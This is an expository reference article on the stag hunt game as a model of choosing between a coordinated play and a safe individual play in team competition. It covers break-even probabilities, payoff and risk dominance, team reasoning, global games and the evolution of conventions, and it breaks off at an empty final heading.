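# The stag hunt as a model for choosing between a coordinated move and a safe individual move in team competition

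## The stag hunt and the choice it models

The stag hunt is a two-player model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Without seeing the other's choice, each player picks either a move that brings a larger gain only if both make it, or a move that secures a smaller gain alone. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson give trade, public goods, rivalry between states and teamwork as examples of the same structure. In teamwork, one member's effort is wasted unless enough of the others also make an effort. In team competition, two teammates face this choice when they could either attack something that neither can take alone or go off separately to collect something modest.

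The name comes from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He was trying to imagine how early humans first worked together, in loose groups that bound nobody and lasted only as long as the need did. When a group hunted a deer, Rousseau wrote, each man understood that he should "keep his position faithfully". But if a hare ran past within reach, he went after it "without scruple" and worried very little that his companions might lose their prey as a result.

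Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he gives no thought to tomorrow. In the game, his motive is different. As the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Rousseau's story leaves open what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth, and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everybody stays put. If the hunters know all of that and the deer is clearly the better prize, the only good reason for a hunter with some foresight to chase the hare is doubt about whether the others will stay. Game theorists call this doubt strategic uncertainty.

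Skyrms finds the same game in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, both get what they most want. A man who rows while the other sits idle wastes his effort, and would have done better to sit idle too.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Call hunting the stag the coordinated move and hunting the hare the safe move. Four numbers then describe the game from one player's side:

| | Teammate makes the coordinated move | Teammate makes the safe move |
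|---|---|---|
| **Player makes the coordinated move** | a | c |
| **Player makes the safe move** | b | d |

The game is a stag hunt when a > b ≥ d > c, the ordering that Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) use in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. Because a is larger than b, a player does better by joining when the teammate joins, and because d is larger than c, a player does better by playing safe when the teammate plays safe. Since b can exceed d, the safe move can yield slightly more when the teammate attempts the coordinated move. Skyrms explains that a lone hare hunter has no competition for the hare.

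In the example used in the rest of this reference, two teammates can strike a strong target together for 5 points each. A player who strikes alone gets 0, and a player who takes the safe objective gets 2 whatever the other does. Each player counts only their own points, so a = 5, b = d = 2 and c = 0.

A best reply is the move that gives a player the most points, given what the other player does. The best reply to a teammate who strikes is to strike (5 against 2), and the best reply to a teammate who plays safe is to play safe (2 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which every player is making a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone. The example has two equilibria in which the players choose their moves without randomizing, one where both strike and one where both play safe. A player who changes alone loses 3 points in the first and 2 points in the second.

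The joint strike is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that both players earn more there than at any other equilibrium, including joint safety. A pair may still fail to reach it. If two teammates have settled into playing safe, neither can get the 5 points by switching to the strike alone, even if both know the points are available.

In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by deserting the partner whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates. In the terms of *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the only motive for deserting in a stag hunt is fear that the partner will desert, while the prisoner's dilemma adds greed.

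The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players choose their moves at random with fixed probabilities. If each teammate strikes with probability 0.4, striking and playing safe give the other the same average score, so neither can gain by changing. This is a poor way to play, because the two make different moves 48% of the time and each averages 2 points, which either could get for certain by playing safe. It is also fragile. If one teammate becomes even slightly more likely to strike, the other does best by striking every time. The equilibrium is mainly useful because 0.4 is also the break-even probability for deciding whether to strike.

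A match between two teams is usually zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The choice between two teammates is not, because both can get 5. The table doesn't list the opposing team's choices separately, since the four payoffs already include their effects. This works if the opposing team would do the same against either plan, but not if the team faces a responding opponent, one who gains what the team loses and adapts to its strategy.

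### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the teammate joins. The two moves pay, on average:

- coordinated move: p × a + (1 − p) × c
- safe move: p × b + (1 − p) × d

Set these equal and collect the terms. The result is p × (a − b) = (1 − p) × (d − c), and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (d − c) / ((a − b) + (d − c))

The threshold p* depends only on a − b, what a player gains by joining a teammate who joins, and d − c, what a player loses by joining a teammate who doesn't. In the example the gain is 3 and the loss is 2, so p* = 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. A strike that the teammate joins 40% of the time averages 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, the same as the safe objective. It averages 2.5 points at 50% and 1.5 at 30%.

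Now raise the safe gain from 2 to 3. The gain from successful joining shrinks to 2, the loss from joining alone grows to 3, and p* = 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6. Both equilibria are still there, and the joint strike is still better for both players. What has changed is how sure a player needs to be. (Once p* passes one half, joint safety becomes what game theorists call the risk-dominant equilibrium, a notion with a section of its own below.)

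Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change p*. When the safe move has the same payoff whatever the other player does, and a lone attempt at the coordinated move yields nothing, p* is the safe payoff divided by the joint payoff. Skyrms's hunters get 3 for a hare and 4 each for a stag, so a hunter needs to be 75% sure that the other will hunt stag before giving up a certain 3 for a possible 4.

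The payoff for joining alone, c, can matter as much as the prize. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the stag hunt with a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = 0, which puts p* at 0.5. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same payoffs for the prize (a) and the safe alternative (b and d) but with c = −10, which raises p* to about 0.92.

### Reading a real move into the table

In a real team game, someone has to decide what counts as choosing stag, and it is rarely a yes-or-no matter. Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a whole way of playing. Formally, they pick a measurable behaviour and set two thresholds on it. Players on one side of both thresholds count as cooperating, players on the other side of both count as defecting, and players in between count as neither. In Gathering, one of their test games, two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam,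 and they measured how often each player fired.

For the two teammates, joining might be defined as being in range of the target at the agreed moment, in good enough shape to matter. A teammate who sets off for the target but arrives too late has not joined. The definition should also depend on the result rather than the route. In Wolfpack, another game that Leibo and colleagues built, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Their learning programs learned two ways of hunting together: some wolves met up first and then hunted, and others found the prey and waited beside it for the partner. Defining joining as "travels with the partner" would miss the second way.

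The table also assumes that the players choose without seeing each other's choice. If one teammate can commit first, in plain view, most of the difficulty disappears. The other's best reply to a visible strike is to strike, and the first player can work this out and should therefore strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry makes this point about stag hunts in which the players move in turn. Real games mostly fall between these two cases, since players pick up hints of what the other is starting to do. The table fits best at the last moment, when a player must commit and still cannot tell what the other will do.

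The cleanest way to get the four payoffs is to play each of the four combinations many times and average the results. Leibo and colleagues did this with the wolves in Wolfpack. Their cooperators were programs trained with a large bonus for a joint capture and a large radius within which the partner counted, and their defectors were programs trained with both small. They matched the programs in every combination until the averages settled. Depending on the settings, the averages formed a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma, or the game of chicken, in which greed is present and fear is not. So the inequalities need checking before anyone computes p*. If b is larger than a, deserting is better even when the teammate is certain to join. In a prisoner's dilemma it is better whatever the teammate does, so there is no break-even probability. Chicken has one, but there the coordinated move is better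 only when the chance that the teammate joins is below it.

Human teams can seldom stage the same situation repeatedly, so they have to rely on match records and judgment. The records probably overstate how well the joint strike works, because teams tend to try it when it looks easy. It is also easy to count the risk of failure twice, in both a and p. If a target is worth 10 points to each teammate but falls only half the time even when both attack it, then a = 5. That value already includes the risk of failure, so p is only the probability that the teammate turns up.

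The other mistake is to measure payoffs in points when the players care about winning. Suppose a pair trails by 8 on the final play. Two safe objectives bring in 4 points and lose the match, while a joint strike brings in 10 and wins it. Measured in wins, the safe move is worth nothing, so a player gives up nothing by striking alone, and p* falls to 0. Measured in points, p* would be 40%, and a player would strike only if the partner were at least that likely to join.

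*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) reports both the payoffs set by a game's rules and the payoffs players actually received. Two learning programs moved around a five-by-five grid. Each earned 25 points if they reached the stag's square together. A program earned 2 points for reaching a plant and lost 1 for reaching the stag alone. Those rules give p* = 3/26, or about 0.12. The researchers then matched programs that had learned to hunt with programs that had settled for plants, in three versions of the grid, and averaged the rewards over 5,000 episodes.

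Two hunters averaged between 8.4 and 15.3 each, far short of 25, because pairs that had learned to hunt did not always end up on the stag together. A lone hunter averaged a little above zero instead of −1, presumably because it still found a plant sometimes. The measured payoffs give a p* between 0.10 and 0.19. This is close to the figure from the rules partly by luck, because the lower joint payoff raises p* while the higher lone payoff lowers it. Correcting only the joint payoff, to 8.4, would have given 0.32.

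In the running example, where the numbers are closer together, an error of a single point does more damage:

| Correction to the example | p* (0.4 before correction) |
|---|---|
| Joint strike pays 4 instead of 5 | 0.50 |
| Joint strike pays 6 instead of 5 | 0.33 |
| Lone strike costs 1 instead of paying 0 | 0.50 |
| Lone strike pays 1 instead of 0 | 0.25 |
| Safe objective pays 3 instead of 2 | 0.60 |
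| Safe objective pays 1 instead of 2 | 0.20 |

The safe payoff is the most important one to estimate accurately, because it is the baseline for both the gain from joining successfully and the loss from joining alone. Overrating it makes joining look both less rewarding and more dangerous. With b = d, an error in the safe payoff shifts p* by that error divided by a − c, or 0.2 per point here.

This matters little to a player who is 90% sure the teammate will join, because striking beats playing safe in every row of the table. At 50% it matters a great deal, because a one-point error in valuing the safe objective changes which move is better, and the estimate of p is itself usually a guess.

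Even when all the payoffs are fixed, players can choose by different rules, and this reference compares three. Aiming at the best joint outcome means making the coordinated move because it leads to the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone, and trusting the teammate to see that too. Weighing the odds means making the coordinated move only when the probability that the teammate joins is higher than p*. Planning for the worst, which game theorists call maximin, means choosing the strategy whose worst result is best. In the two-teammate example, that is the safe objective, which guarantees 2 points.

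## The case for aiming at the best joint outcome

If the two teammates in the running example could talk before choosing, they would agree to strike together, because each gets 5 points that way and 2 by playing safe. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people in this position don't need to talk. As van Damme and Carlsson put his principle, the players know they would persuade each other to make the joint move, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

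This argument suits a match well because teammates often have no time to talk but usually know each other well enough to guess how the talk would have gone. They also don't need to estimate p to use it.

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to pick one equilibrium when a game has several. Their two main criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance, can conflict in a stag hunt, and they gave priority to payoff dominance, which favors the equilibrium that is better for every player. According to Gold and Colman's *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018), Harsanyi and Selten reasoned that risk matters only when players are unsure what the others will do, and that players need not be unsure when a single equilibrium is best for all.

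Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew their justification for the payoff-dominance principle was questionable, and Gold and Colman say the two saw the principle as a stopgap. It is an extra axiom that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. It gives the right answer but doesn't explain how a player who cares about their own payoff would reach it.

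The game theorist Robert Aumann later persuaded Harsanyi to give up the principle. In Aumann's version of the stag hunt (a = 9, b = 8, d = 7, c = 0), a player who plays safe gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and only 7 otherwise. Every player therefore wants the other to make the coordinated move, whatever their own plan, so the listener learns nothing from a promise to join. If players can't settle the matter by talking, they can't settle it by imagining a conversation, so Schelling's shortcut fails too. The objection has less force in the running example, where a player who plays safe gets 2 regardless and has no motive to mislead anyone. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, instead measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimated from this how probable each equilibrium is, and picked the most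 probable.

### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

The stag hunt is an awkward test of whether players should aim at the best joint outcome, because they have a respectable reason for playing safe. Schelling described a cleaner game, which Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and if they fail to match they get nothing. Either choice can leave a player with nothing, so Low has no safety advantage to make up for its lower payoff.

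*Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2014) cites experiments in which over 90% of people pick High. Yet standard game theory does not show that they should. A player's best reply is High if the other chooses High, and Low if the other chooses Low, so the player needs to predict the other's choice. But the other player is in the same position and will choose High only if they expect High from the first. Best-reply reasoning is therefore circular. It can establish that both-High and both-Low are equilibria, but it gives no way to choose between them.

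According to Gold and Colman, a player can't break the circle by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low. That assumption favors High, which averages 1 point against 0.5 for Low, but the other player can follow the same reasoning and would then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Nor is it enough that High stands out, because a player still has no reason to choose it unless they expect the other to do the same. Assuming equal odds is reasonable as practical advice, since High is the better choice whenever the other player picks it more than a third of the time, but it doesn't explain why two fully rational players, each aware that the other is rational, would both pick High.

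Gold recounts in a chapter of the *Routledge Handbook on Collective Intentionality* that Bacharach and another economist, Robert Sugden, separately developed a different answer. They called it team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", finds the combination of moves that is best for the team, and does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo the best combination is both-High, so each plays High. In the running example the four combinations bring the pair 10, 2, 2 and 4 points, so each strikes. If both players reason this way and both know it, neither has to predict the teammate's move, because the best combination already includes it.

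Aiming at the best joint outcome differs from generosity, though the two are easily confused. Suppose each Hi-Lo player cares about the other's payoff as much as their own. The two always receive the same amount, so any weighted average of their payoffs leaves the table unchanged. Each player's best choice still depends on what they expect the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of them. Gold and Colman conclude that changing what the players want is not enough, and that they also have to choose as a pair.

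Team reasoning works only when one combination of moves is better than all the others. Suppose two strong targets are open, and a pair that attacks either one together earns 5 points each. The question "what should we do?" then has two equally good answers. If each player picks a target at random, they meet half the time and average 2.5 points each, barely more than the 2 they could get for certain. The pair needs a convention agreed in advance, such as always attacking the target on the left first.

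The players also need a view of what is best for the team. Bacharach used the average of the members' payoffs. Karpus and Radzvilas object that this can sacrifice one member to another. In one of their games, the pair can choose between an outcome that pays 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and an outcome that pays 4 to each. The first has the higher average, but Karpus and Radzvilas think people who reason as a team would choose the second, because nobody would willingly join a team that left them so badly off. The dispute does not affect the running example, where the joint strike is best for each player as well as for the total. It would matter for a play in which one teammate draws the defenders away so that the other can score. Whether the decoy is being sacrificed depends on whether they care about the points the other scores.

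### When teammates share one payoff

Until now each player in the running example has counted only their own points. In many team competitions that is the wrong way to count, because the result belongs to the team. Under a shared payoff, every teammate's payoff is the team's total, and the table becomes:

| | Teammate strikes | Teammate plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player strikes** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
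| **Player plays safe** | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

So a = 10, b = 2, c = 2 and d = 4. A player gains 10 − 2 = 8 by joining a teammate who strikes, and loses 4 − 2 = 2 by striking alone. The break-even probability is

p* = 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2

which is half of what it was. At p = 0.2 both moves bring the team 3.6 points on average, and above that the strike is better.

A player who strikes alone still loses 2 points, because a failed lone strike does not lower the teammate's score. The gain from joining a teammate's strike rises from 3 to 8, because the player now also counts the 5 points that the teammate would otherwise miss.

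Sharing halves p* whenever the safe move earns the same regardless of what the teammate does and a lone strike earns nothing. With a safe objective worth 3 points, p* falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In Aumann's game, a player who counts only their own points needs to be 87.5% sure of the other, while a player who counts the total needs to be 37.5% sure. When two players share everything, p* is always below one half, because joining gains 2a − (b + c) if the teammate joins and loses 2d − (b + c) if the teammate doesn't, and a is always larger than d. A full sharer should therefore strike even if the teammate has only an even chance of joining. Zizzo (2004) proved more generally, in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, that if the players' interests are brought close enough together, the outcome with the highest total is always an equilibrium and becomes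 both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

A player who gives some weight to a teammate's points needs less assurance to attempt the coordinated move. If a player gives their own points a weight of w and the teammate's 1 − w, the break-even probability in the running example is 0.4 × w. That is 0.4 for a player who cares only about their own tally, 0.3 for one who gives it three quarters of the weight, and 0.2 for one who weighs both tallies equally. So a player whose contract or place in the side depends on personal statistics may need more assurance than they would if only the team's score mattered.

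However, both playing safe is still an equilibrium. If the teammate plays safe, the team gets 4 when the player also plays safe and 2 when the player strikes alone. Switching alone therefore loses the team 2 points, the same loss as when each player counted only their own points.

Subtracting 2 from every entry in the table, which does not affect the choice, leaves 8 for striking together, 2 for playing safe together, and 0 for a mismatch. That is a Hi-Lo game. Gold and Colman say that this is the most one can hope for from changing the payoffs of a stag hunt: the players' interests line up completely and two equilibria remain. (Designers of learning programs can set up the same situation by giving every program the team's reward, and a later section looks at how that works out.)

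Still, the case for the coordinated move is strongest here. Neither player can profit at the other's expense, striking alone loses little compared with the prize, and the last step is the one nearly everyone takes in Hi-Lo. Two people who ask "what should we do?" will take that step without needing the 20%.

### A bet with a stranger

Van Damme and Carlsson test the argument with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, B, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if B declines. You cannot communicate with B. If you decline, you win and lose nothing, so the bet is a stag hunt with a = 10,000, b = d = 0 and c = −90,000. You and B each do better if you both accept than if you both decline, and if you could talk you would presumably agree to accept. By Schelling's argument, you should accept.

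They believe that many people would hesitate, even after talking to B. This is a guess, but the arithmetic supports hesitating. The break-even probability that B accepts is 90,000 / (10,000 + 90,000) = 0.9, so anyone who thinks B is more than 10% likely to decline does better by declining. B can work this out too, and may decline for fear that you have such a doubt.

They object more broadly to the step from "we would agree on this" to "I should do it". They write that arguments like Schelling's "almost amount to simply postulating collective rationality". They want an answer that starts from individuals, each deciding under uncertainty about the others.

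A team reasoner can accept this objection. Some pairs reason collectively and others don't, and the rule is meant for people who know they are a team. B is a stranger, but suppose a married couple with one bank account is offered the same bet. Their household gains $20,000 if both accept and loses $90,000 if only one does. For them p* is 90,000 / (110,000 + 90,000) = 0.45, and a couple who trust each other will be well above that. The threshold is still high for a couple who share little besides the account.

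This reply depends mostly on the word "know". In Sugden's account, which the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote, a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it, which includes having beliefs about how the others reason. Neither wearing the same shirt nor the payoffs settle whether players meet that condition. Gold and Colman defend team reasoning as rational for people who already identify with a group, but they think it is probably impossible to prove that identifying with a group is rational in the first place.

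Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a player should do when they think as a member of the team but aren't sure their teammate does. Sugden thinks the player should hold back from the coordinated move until they have some assurance about the teammate. Bacharach thinks the player should make the move if doing so is best for the team on average, after accounting for the doubt about the teammate. On either view, the player needs some estimate of how the teammate thinks, which Schelling's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

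Two regulars who have run the play together all season can each be almost certain that the other will join in, so they can strike without thinking about it. Two players who met an hour ago may disagree about whether they are a team. Suppose one counts the team's total and the other counts only their own points. The first should strike if the second is more than 20% likely to join. The second will join only if they think the first is more than 40% likely to strike, and they may not know that the first is thinking about the team.

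## The case for weighing the odds that teammates will join

Two teammates must choose a move even if they can't be sure that they both think as a team. Each can estimate the probability that the other will join and compare it with the break-even probability p*. This works whether the other reasons as a member of the team, counts only their own points or acts out of habit, because the calculation uses only the probability of joining.

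The odds that a teammate will join are hard to estimate. A player may know a great deal about a regular partner but nothing about a stranger. With a stranger, the obvious starting point is to treat both moves as equally likely, and game theorists have done a good deal of work on whether that assumption is justified.

### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two players and two moves, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move is the better reply to a teammate who is equally likely to make either move. In the running example, striking beside such a teammate averages 2.5 points and the safe objective is worth 2, so the joint strike is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. If the safe objective is worth 3, joint safety becomes risk-dominant, but the joint strike is still payoff-dominant.

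The two moves have the same expected payoff at p*, so if a teammate is equally likely to join or not, the coordinated move is better exactly when p* is below one half. This happens exactly when a − b, the loss from abandoning a joint strike, is larger than d − c, the loss from leaving joint safety to strike alone. Harsanyi and Selten's original definition, as van Damme (2002) presents it in *Strategic Equilibrium*, multiplies the two players' losses at each equilibrium and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. In a symmetric game both players lose the same amount, so the test is whether (a − b)² is larger than (d − c)², which gives the same answer.

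| Game | Coordinated move against a fifty-fifty teammate | Safe move against a fifty-fifty teammate | p* | (a − b)² | (d − c)² | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, safe gain 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 4 | Joint strike |
| Running example, safe gain 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 9 | Joint safety |
| Aumann's game (9, 8, 7, 0) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 49 | Joint safety |

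In Aumann's game, both players do best when they hunt the stag together. A hunter who deserts the joint hunt loses only 1 point, but one who goes after the stag alone loses 7.

The product test is useful when the teammates' payoffs differ, as they do for the two players who met an hour ago and disagree about whether they are a team. If the safe objective is worth 3, the player who counts only their own points has a p* of 0.6, and the one who counts the team's total has a p* of 0.3. Van Damme shows that the product test is equivalent to checking whether the two break-even probabilities sum to less than one, in which case the coordinated equilibrium is risk-dominant. Here they sum to 0.9, so the joint strike is risk-dominant for this pair. The products of the losses give the same result, with 2 × 7 = 14 for the joint strike and 3 × 3 = 9 for joint safety. However, the player who counts only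 their own points still needs to be 60% sure that the other will join.

A shared payoff keeps p* below one half, so risk dominance and payoff dominance always agree. Partial sharing can be enough to make the joint strike risk-dominant. With a safe gain of 3, this happens once each player gives the teammate's points more than a sixth of the weight.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from four axioms for games of this kind. The first is that either one equilibrium dominates the other or neither does. The second is that neither dominates if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. The third is that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, without changing anything else, cannot count against it. The fourth is that two games with the same best replies must have the same dominance relation.

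Payoff dominance violates the last of these axioms. Suppose the safe objective is worth 3 points to each player and a new rule takes 3 points from a player whenever the teammate strikes. Players can't affect their own fines, so every best reply stays the same and p* is still 0.6. But the joint strike now gives each player 2 points and joint safety gives 3, so joint safety becomes the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore has to give up payoff dominance. A team reasoner can reasonably reject the axiom, because a team cares about points that one member's move takes from another, even when those points give neither player a reason to move differently.

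### Beliefs about a teammate's beliefs

As in Hi-Lo, if both players assume the other is equally likely to choose either option, each can work out what the other will do, and the assumption no longer holds. Harsanyi and Selten avoid this problem by treating the players' first beliefs as a starting point that they then revise.

In Van Damme's account, both players know that the solution is either the joint strike or joint safety, but not which. Each player assumes the other already knows which, and assigns some probability z to the joint strike. A player strikes if their z is above p*. Neither can see the other's z, so each treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and concludes that the other will strike with probability 1 − p*.

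In the running example this probability is 0.6, above the required 0.4, so both players strike. With a safe gain of 3, the predicted probability is 0.4 and the required one is 0.6, so both play safe. In Aumann's game a hunter expects the other to go for the stag with probability one in eight, but would need seven in eight. Because the game is symmetric, both players choose the same reply, and the two replies already form an equilibrium. Only their beliefs then have to change, from 0.6 to certainty in the running example. If the players' first plans conflict, they go through a longer adjustment that Harsanyi and Selten call the tracing procedure, in which each player gradually puts less weight on the first beliefs and more on what the other is now planning.

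The weak point is the assumption that all values of z are equally likely. Van Damme and Carlsson call selection rules of this type "somewhat ad hoc". If most pairs in a squad have struck together before, a player would expect z to be high, and the prediction would rise with it. Real teams nearly always have some context like this, but Harsanyi and Selten left it out on purpose because they wanted a solution that depends only on the mathematical structure of the game.

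Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, so they would still have recommended the joint strike at a safe gain of 3. According to van Damme, Harsanyi's 1995 theory looked for the least risky equilibrium by comparing all of them at once, and did not rank them by payoff. The older theory compared equilibria in pairs, and in games with more than two moves those comparisons can be circular, with A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

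### When players see the payoffs slightly wrong

A stronger defence of risk dominance doesn't start by assuming what players believe about each other. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) suppose that the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games and that each player sees them with a small private error. They call this a global game.

To apply their argument to the running example, suppose the safe objective could be worth anything from −1 to 6 points, with all values equally likely. Each player gets a reading of this value that may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and neither sees the other's reading. A joint strike is still worth 5 points and a lone strike 0.

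1. A player whose reading is above 5 plays safe, because the safe objective looks better than even a successful strike.
2. Now take a reading of 4.9. A joint strike would still be slightly better, but there is a 12.5% chance that the teammate's reading is above 5, in which case the teammate will play safe. Striking therefore averages at most 0.875 × 5, or about 4.4 points, which is less than 4.9. The same calculation rules out a strike at any reading above about 4.85.
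3. Both players can work this out, so each knows that a teammate with a reading above 4.85 will play safe. That makes striking a mistake at readings down to about 4.72, which in turn makes it a mistake down to about 4.60.
4. The steps get smaller and stop at 2.5. A player with exactly that reading thinks the teammate equally likely to have a higher or a lower one, so a strike averages half of 5, the same as the safe objective.

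The same reasoning works from the other end. Players whose reading is below 0 should strike whatever their teammates do, because the safe objective loses points. That makes striking the better choice for readings up to about 0.15, which in turn makes it the better choice up to about 0.28, and repeating the argument eventually extends this to 2.5. So players strike when their reading is below 2.5 and play safe when it is above 2.5, as risk dominance recommends. Since p* here is the safe payoff divided by 5, the boundary is where p* equals one half.

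Making the errors a hundred times smaller would add steps but would not move the boundary. For games with two players and two moves, van Damme and Carlsson also found that the answer hardly depends on how the errors are distributed or on what the players believed beforehand, as long as the players think the payoffs could be extreme enough to settle the choice in favor of either move.

Such small errors matter because they remove common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A player who reads 3 knows that the objective is worth between 2.9 and 3.1 and that the teammate reads at most 3.2, but the teammate may then believe that the player reads as much as 3.4. A long enough chain of such beliefs reaches readings above 5, where striking makes no sense. In *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, Shin, Rob and Morris (1995)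 turned this into a general test. They measure how far doubts can spread through the players' beliefs about one another, and compare this with how sure players must be that the others will play an equilibrium before playing it is their own best reply. If the required confidence is low enough by that measure, the equilibrium is the only one left. The test also covers games with more than two moves.

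The argument requires a lot of reasoning if it is meant to describe how people think. With errors of up to 0.1, a player needs 35 steps of the kind in item 3 to rule out a strike at a reading of 3. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau assumed his hunters were much less rational than this.

### Doubts that players do not share

A more serious objection is that the argument relies on a particular kind of uncertainty. In the global game, both players judge the same objective, so a high reading is evidence that the teammate's reading is high too. In their stag hunt paper, Van Damme and Carlsson analyzed a different case, based on Rousseau's story, in which each hunter may or may not see a hare, independently of the other.

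In the running example, the safe objective is worth 3. Suppose each player independently has a small probability e of getting a private opening worth 6, which they always take. If a player without an opening expects the teammate to strike unless the teammate has one, striking is worth 5 × (1 − e) on average. This is at least 3 as long as e is no more than 0.4, and it is 4.75 when e is 5%. So both players striking whenever they have no opening is an equilibrium, even though joint safety is risk-dominant. Both playing safe whenever they have no opening is also still an equilibrium, so the uncertainty doesn't determine which one they will play.

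The difference is whether doubt grows as the players think about it. In the global game it does, because worrying about the teammate's reading leads to worrying about what the teammate thinks of one's own, and so on. With private openings, the doubt stays at 5%. Harsanyi had already shown in 1973 that small, independent disturbances to each player's payoffs are compatible with every equilibrium of almost any game, so they can't be used to select one.

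Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that one can't say in the abstract which kind of uncertainty is appropriate. Two teammates judging the same objective from different positions have shared doubts, while doubts caused by a sore knee or a private temptation are independent. Rational players therefore need not follow risk dominance in every stag hunt. Comparing the odds with p* works in both cases. If the chance of a private opening is 5%, a willing teammate joins with probability 0.95, well above the 0.6 required.

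The players' shared expectations can also change the answer, even when they are judging the same thing. Yildiz's *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, analyses two partners who may invest in a project. Investing yields θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out yields 0, so p* is 1 − θ and risk dominance favours investing when θ is above one half. This is the cut-off if the errors in the partners' private estimates vanish while their shared uncertainty about θ stays the same. If both shrink together in the right proportion, the cut-off can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the value the partners expected beforehand. In one case that Yildiz's formula covers, partners who expected θ to be about 0.82 invest whenever their estimate is above 0.3, accepting a p* as high as 0.7, while partners who expected 0.18 invest only if their estimate is above 0.7. A squad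 whose members start a match expecting joint attacks to go well, and know that they share this expectation, may therefore keep attacking after the situation has become less favourable.

### Counting the mistakes it takes to change a habit

Players may also settle on an equilibrium without much reasoning. In the model from *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), members of a group repeatedly play the same coordination game with different partners. Each makes the best reply to an incomplete record of what others have done, but occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time in the long run. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar result the same year.

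A simplified club of twelve illustrates the reason. Each week the members pair off, and each makes the best reply to the share of the club that struck the week before, except for a 1% chance of making the other move by mistake. With a safe gain of 2, p* is 0.4, so a member strikes if at least five of the twelve struck last week. Five members striking by mistake in the same week are therefore enough to switch a club that always plays safe to striking, while eight must mistakenly play safe at once to switch a club that always strikes.

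| Safe gain | p* | Mistakes needed to leave joint safety | Mistakes needed to leave the joint strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8 | 5 |

Five mistakes in one week happen about once in 13 million weeks, and eight about once in 21 trillion. Over a long enough time, the club with a safe gain of 2 will therefore strike almost every week, and the club with a safe gain of 3 will play safe almost every week. A club of any size leaves joint safety only when at least a share p* of its members make mistakes in the same week, and it leaves the joint strike only when at least a share 1 − p* do. The risk-dominant habit is therefore harder to upset, and its advantage grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. According to *Building Stable Conventions*, this remains true when members meet only some of the others, whatever the network of contacts, provided all mistakes are equally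 likely.

Risk dominance may matter little for an actual team because the change it predicts can take so long. A club that starts out playing safe, with a safe gain of 2, should expect to wait 13 million weeks before it changes. The economist Glenn Ellison made this objection in 1993, and *Coalitional stochastic stability (2008)* repeats it. If members slip 10% of the time, the wait falls to about 230 weeks, still more than four years. For one squad over one season, its starting habit is a much better predictor than risk dominance.

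The same work cites an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who proved in 1996 that almost any habit can survive if the error rates are chosen to suit it. In the club with a safe gain of 3, suppose members slip once in 100 weeks when the habit is to play safe but only once in 10,000 when the habit is to strike, perhaps because they concentrate harder with more at stake. The eight slips needed to end the safe habit are then about 6,000 times as likely as the five needed to end the joint strike. The joint strike therefore becomes the lasting habit, although it isn't risk-dominant.

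### Prediction and advice

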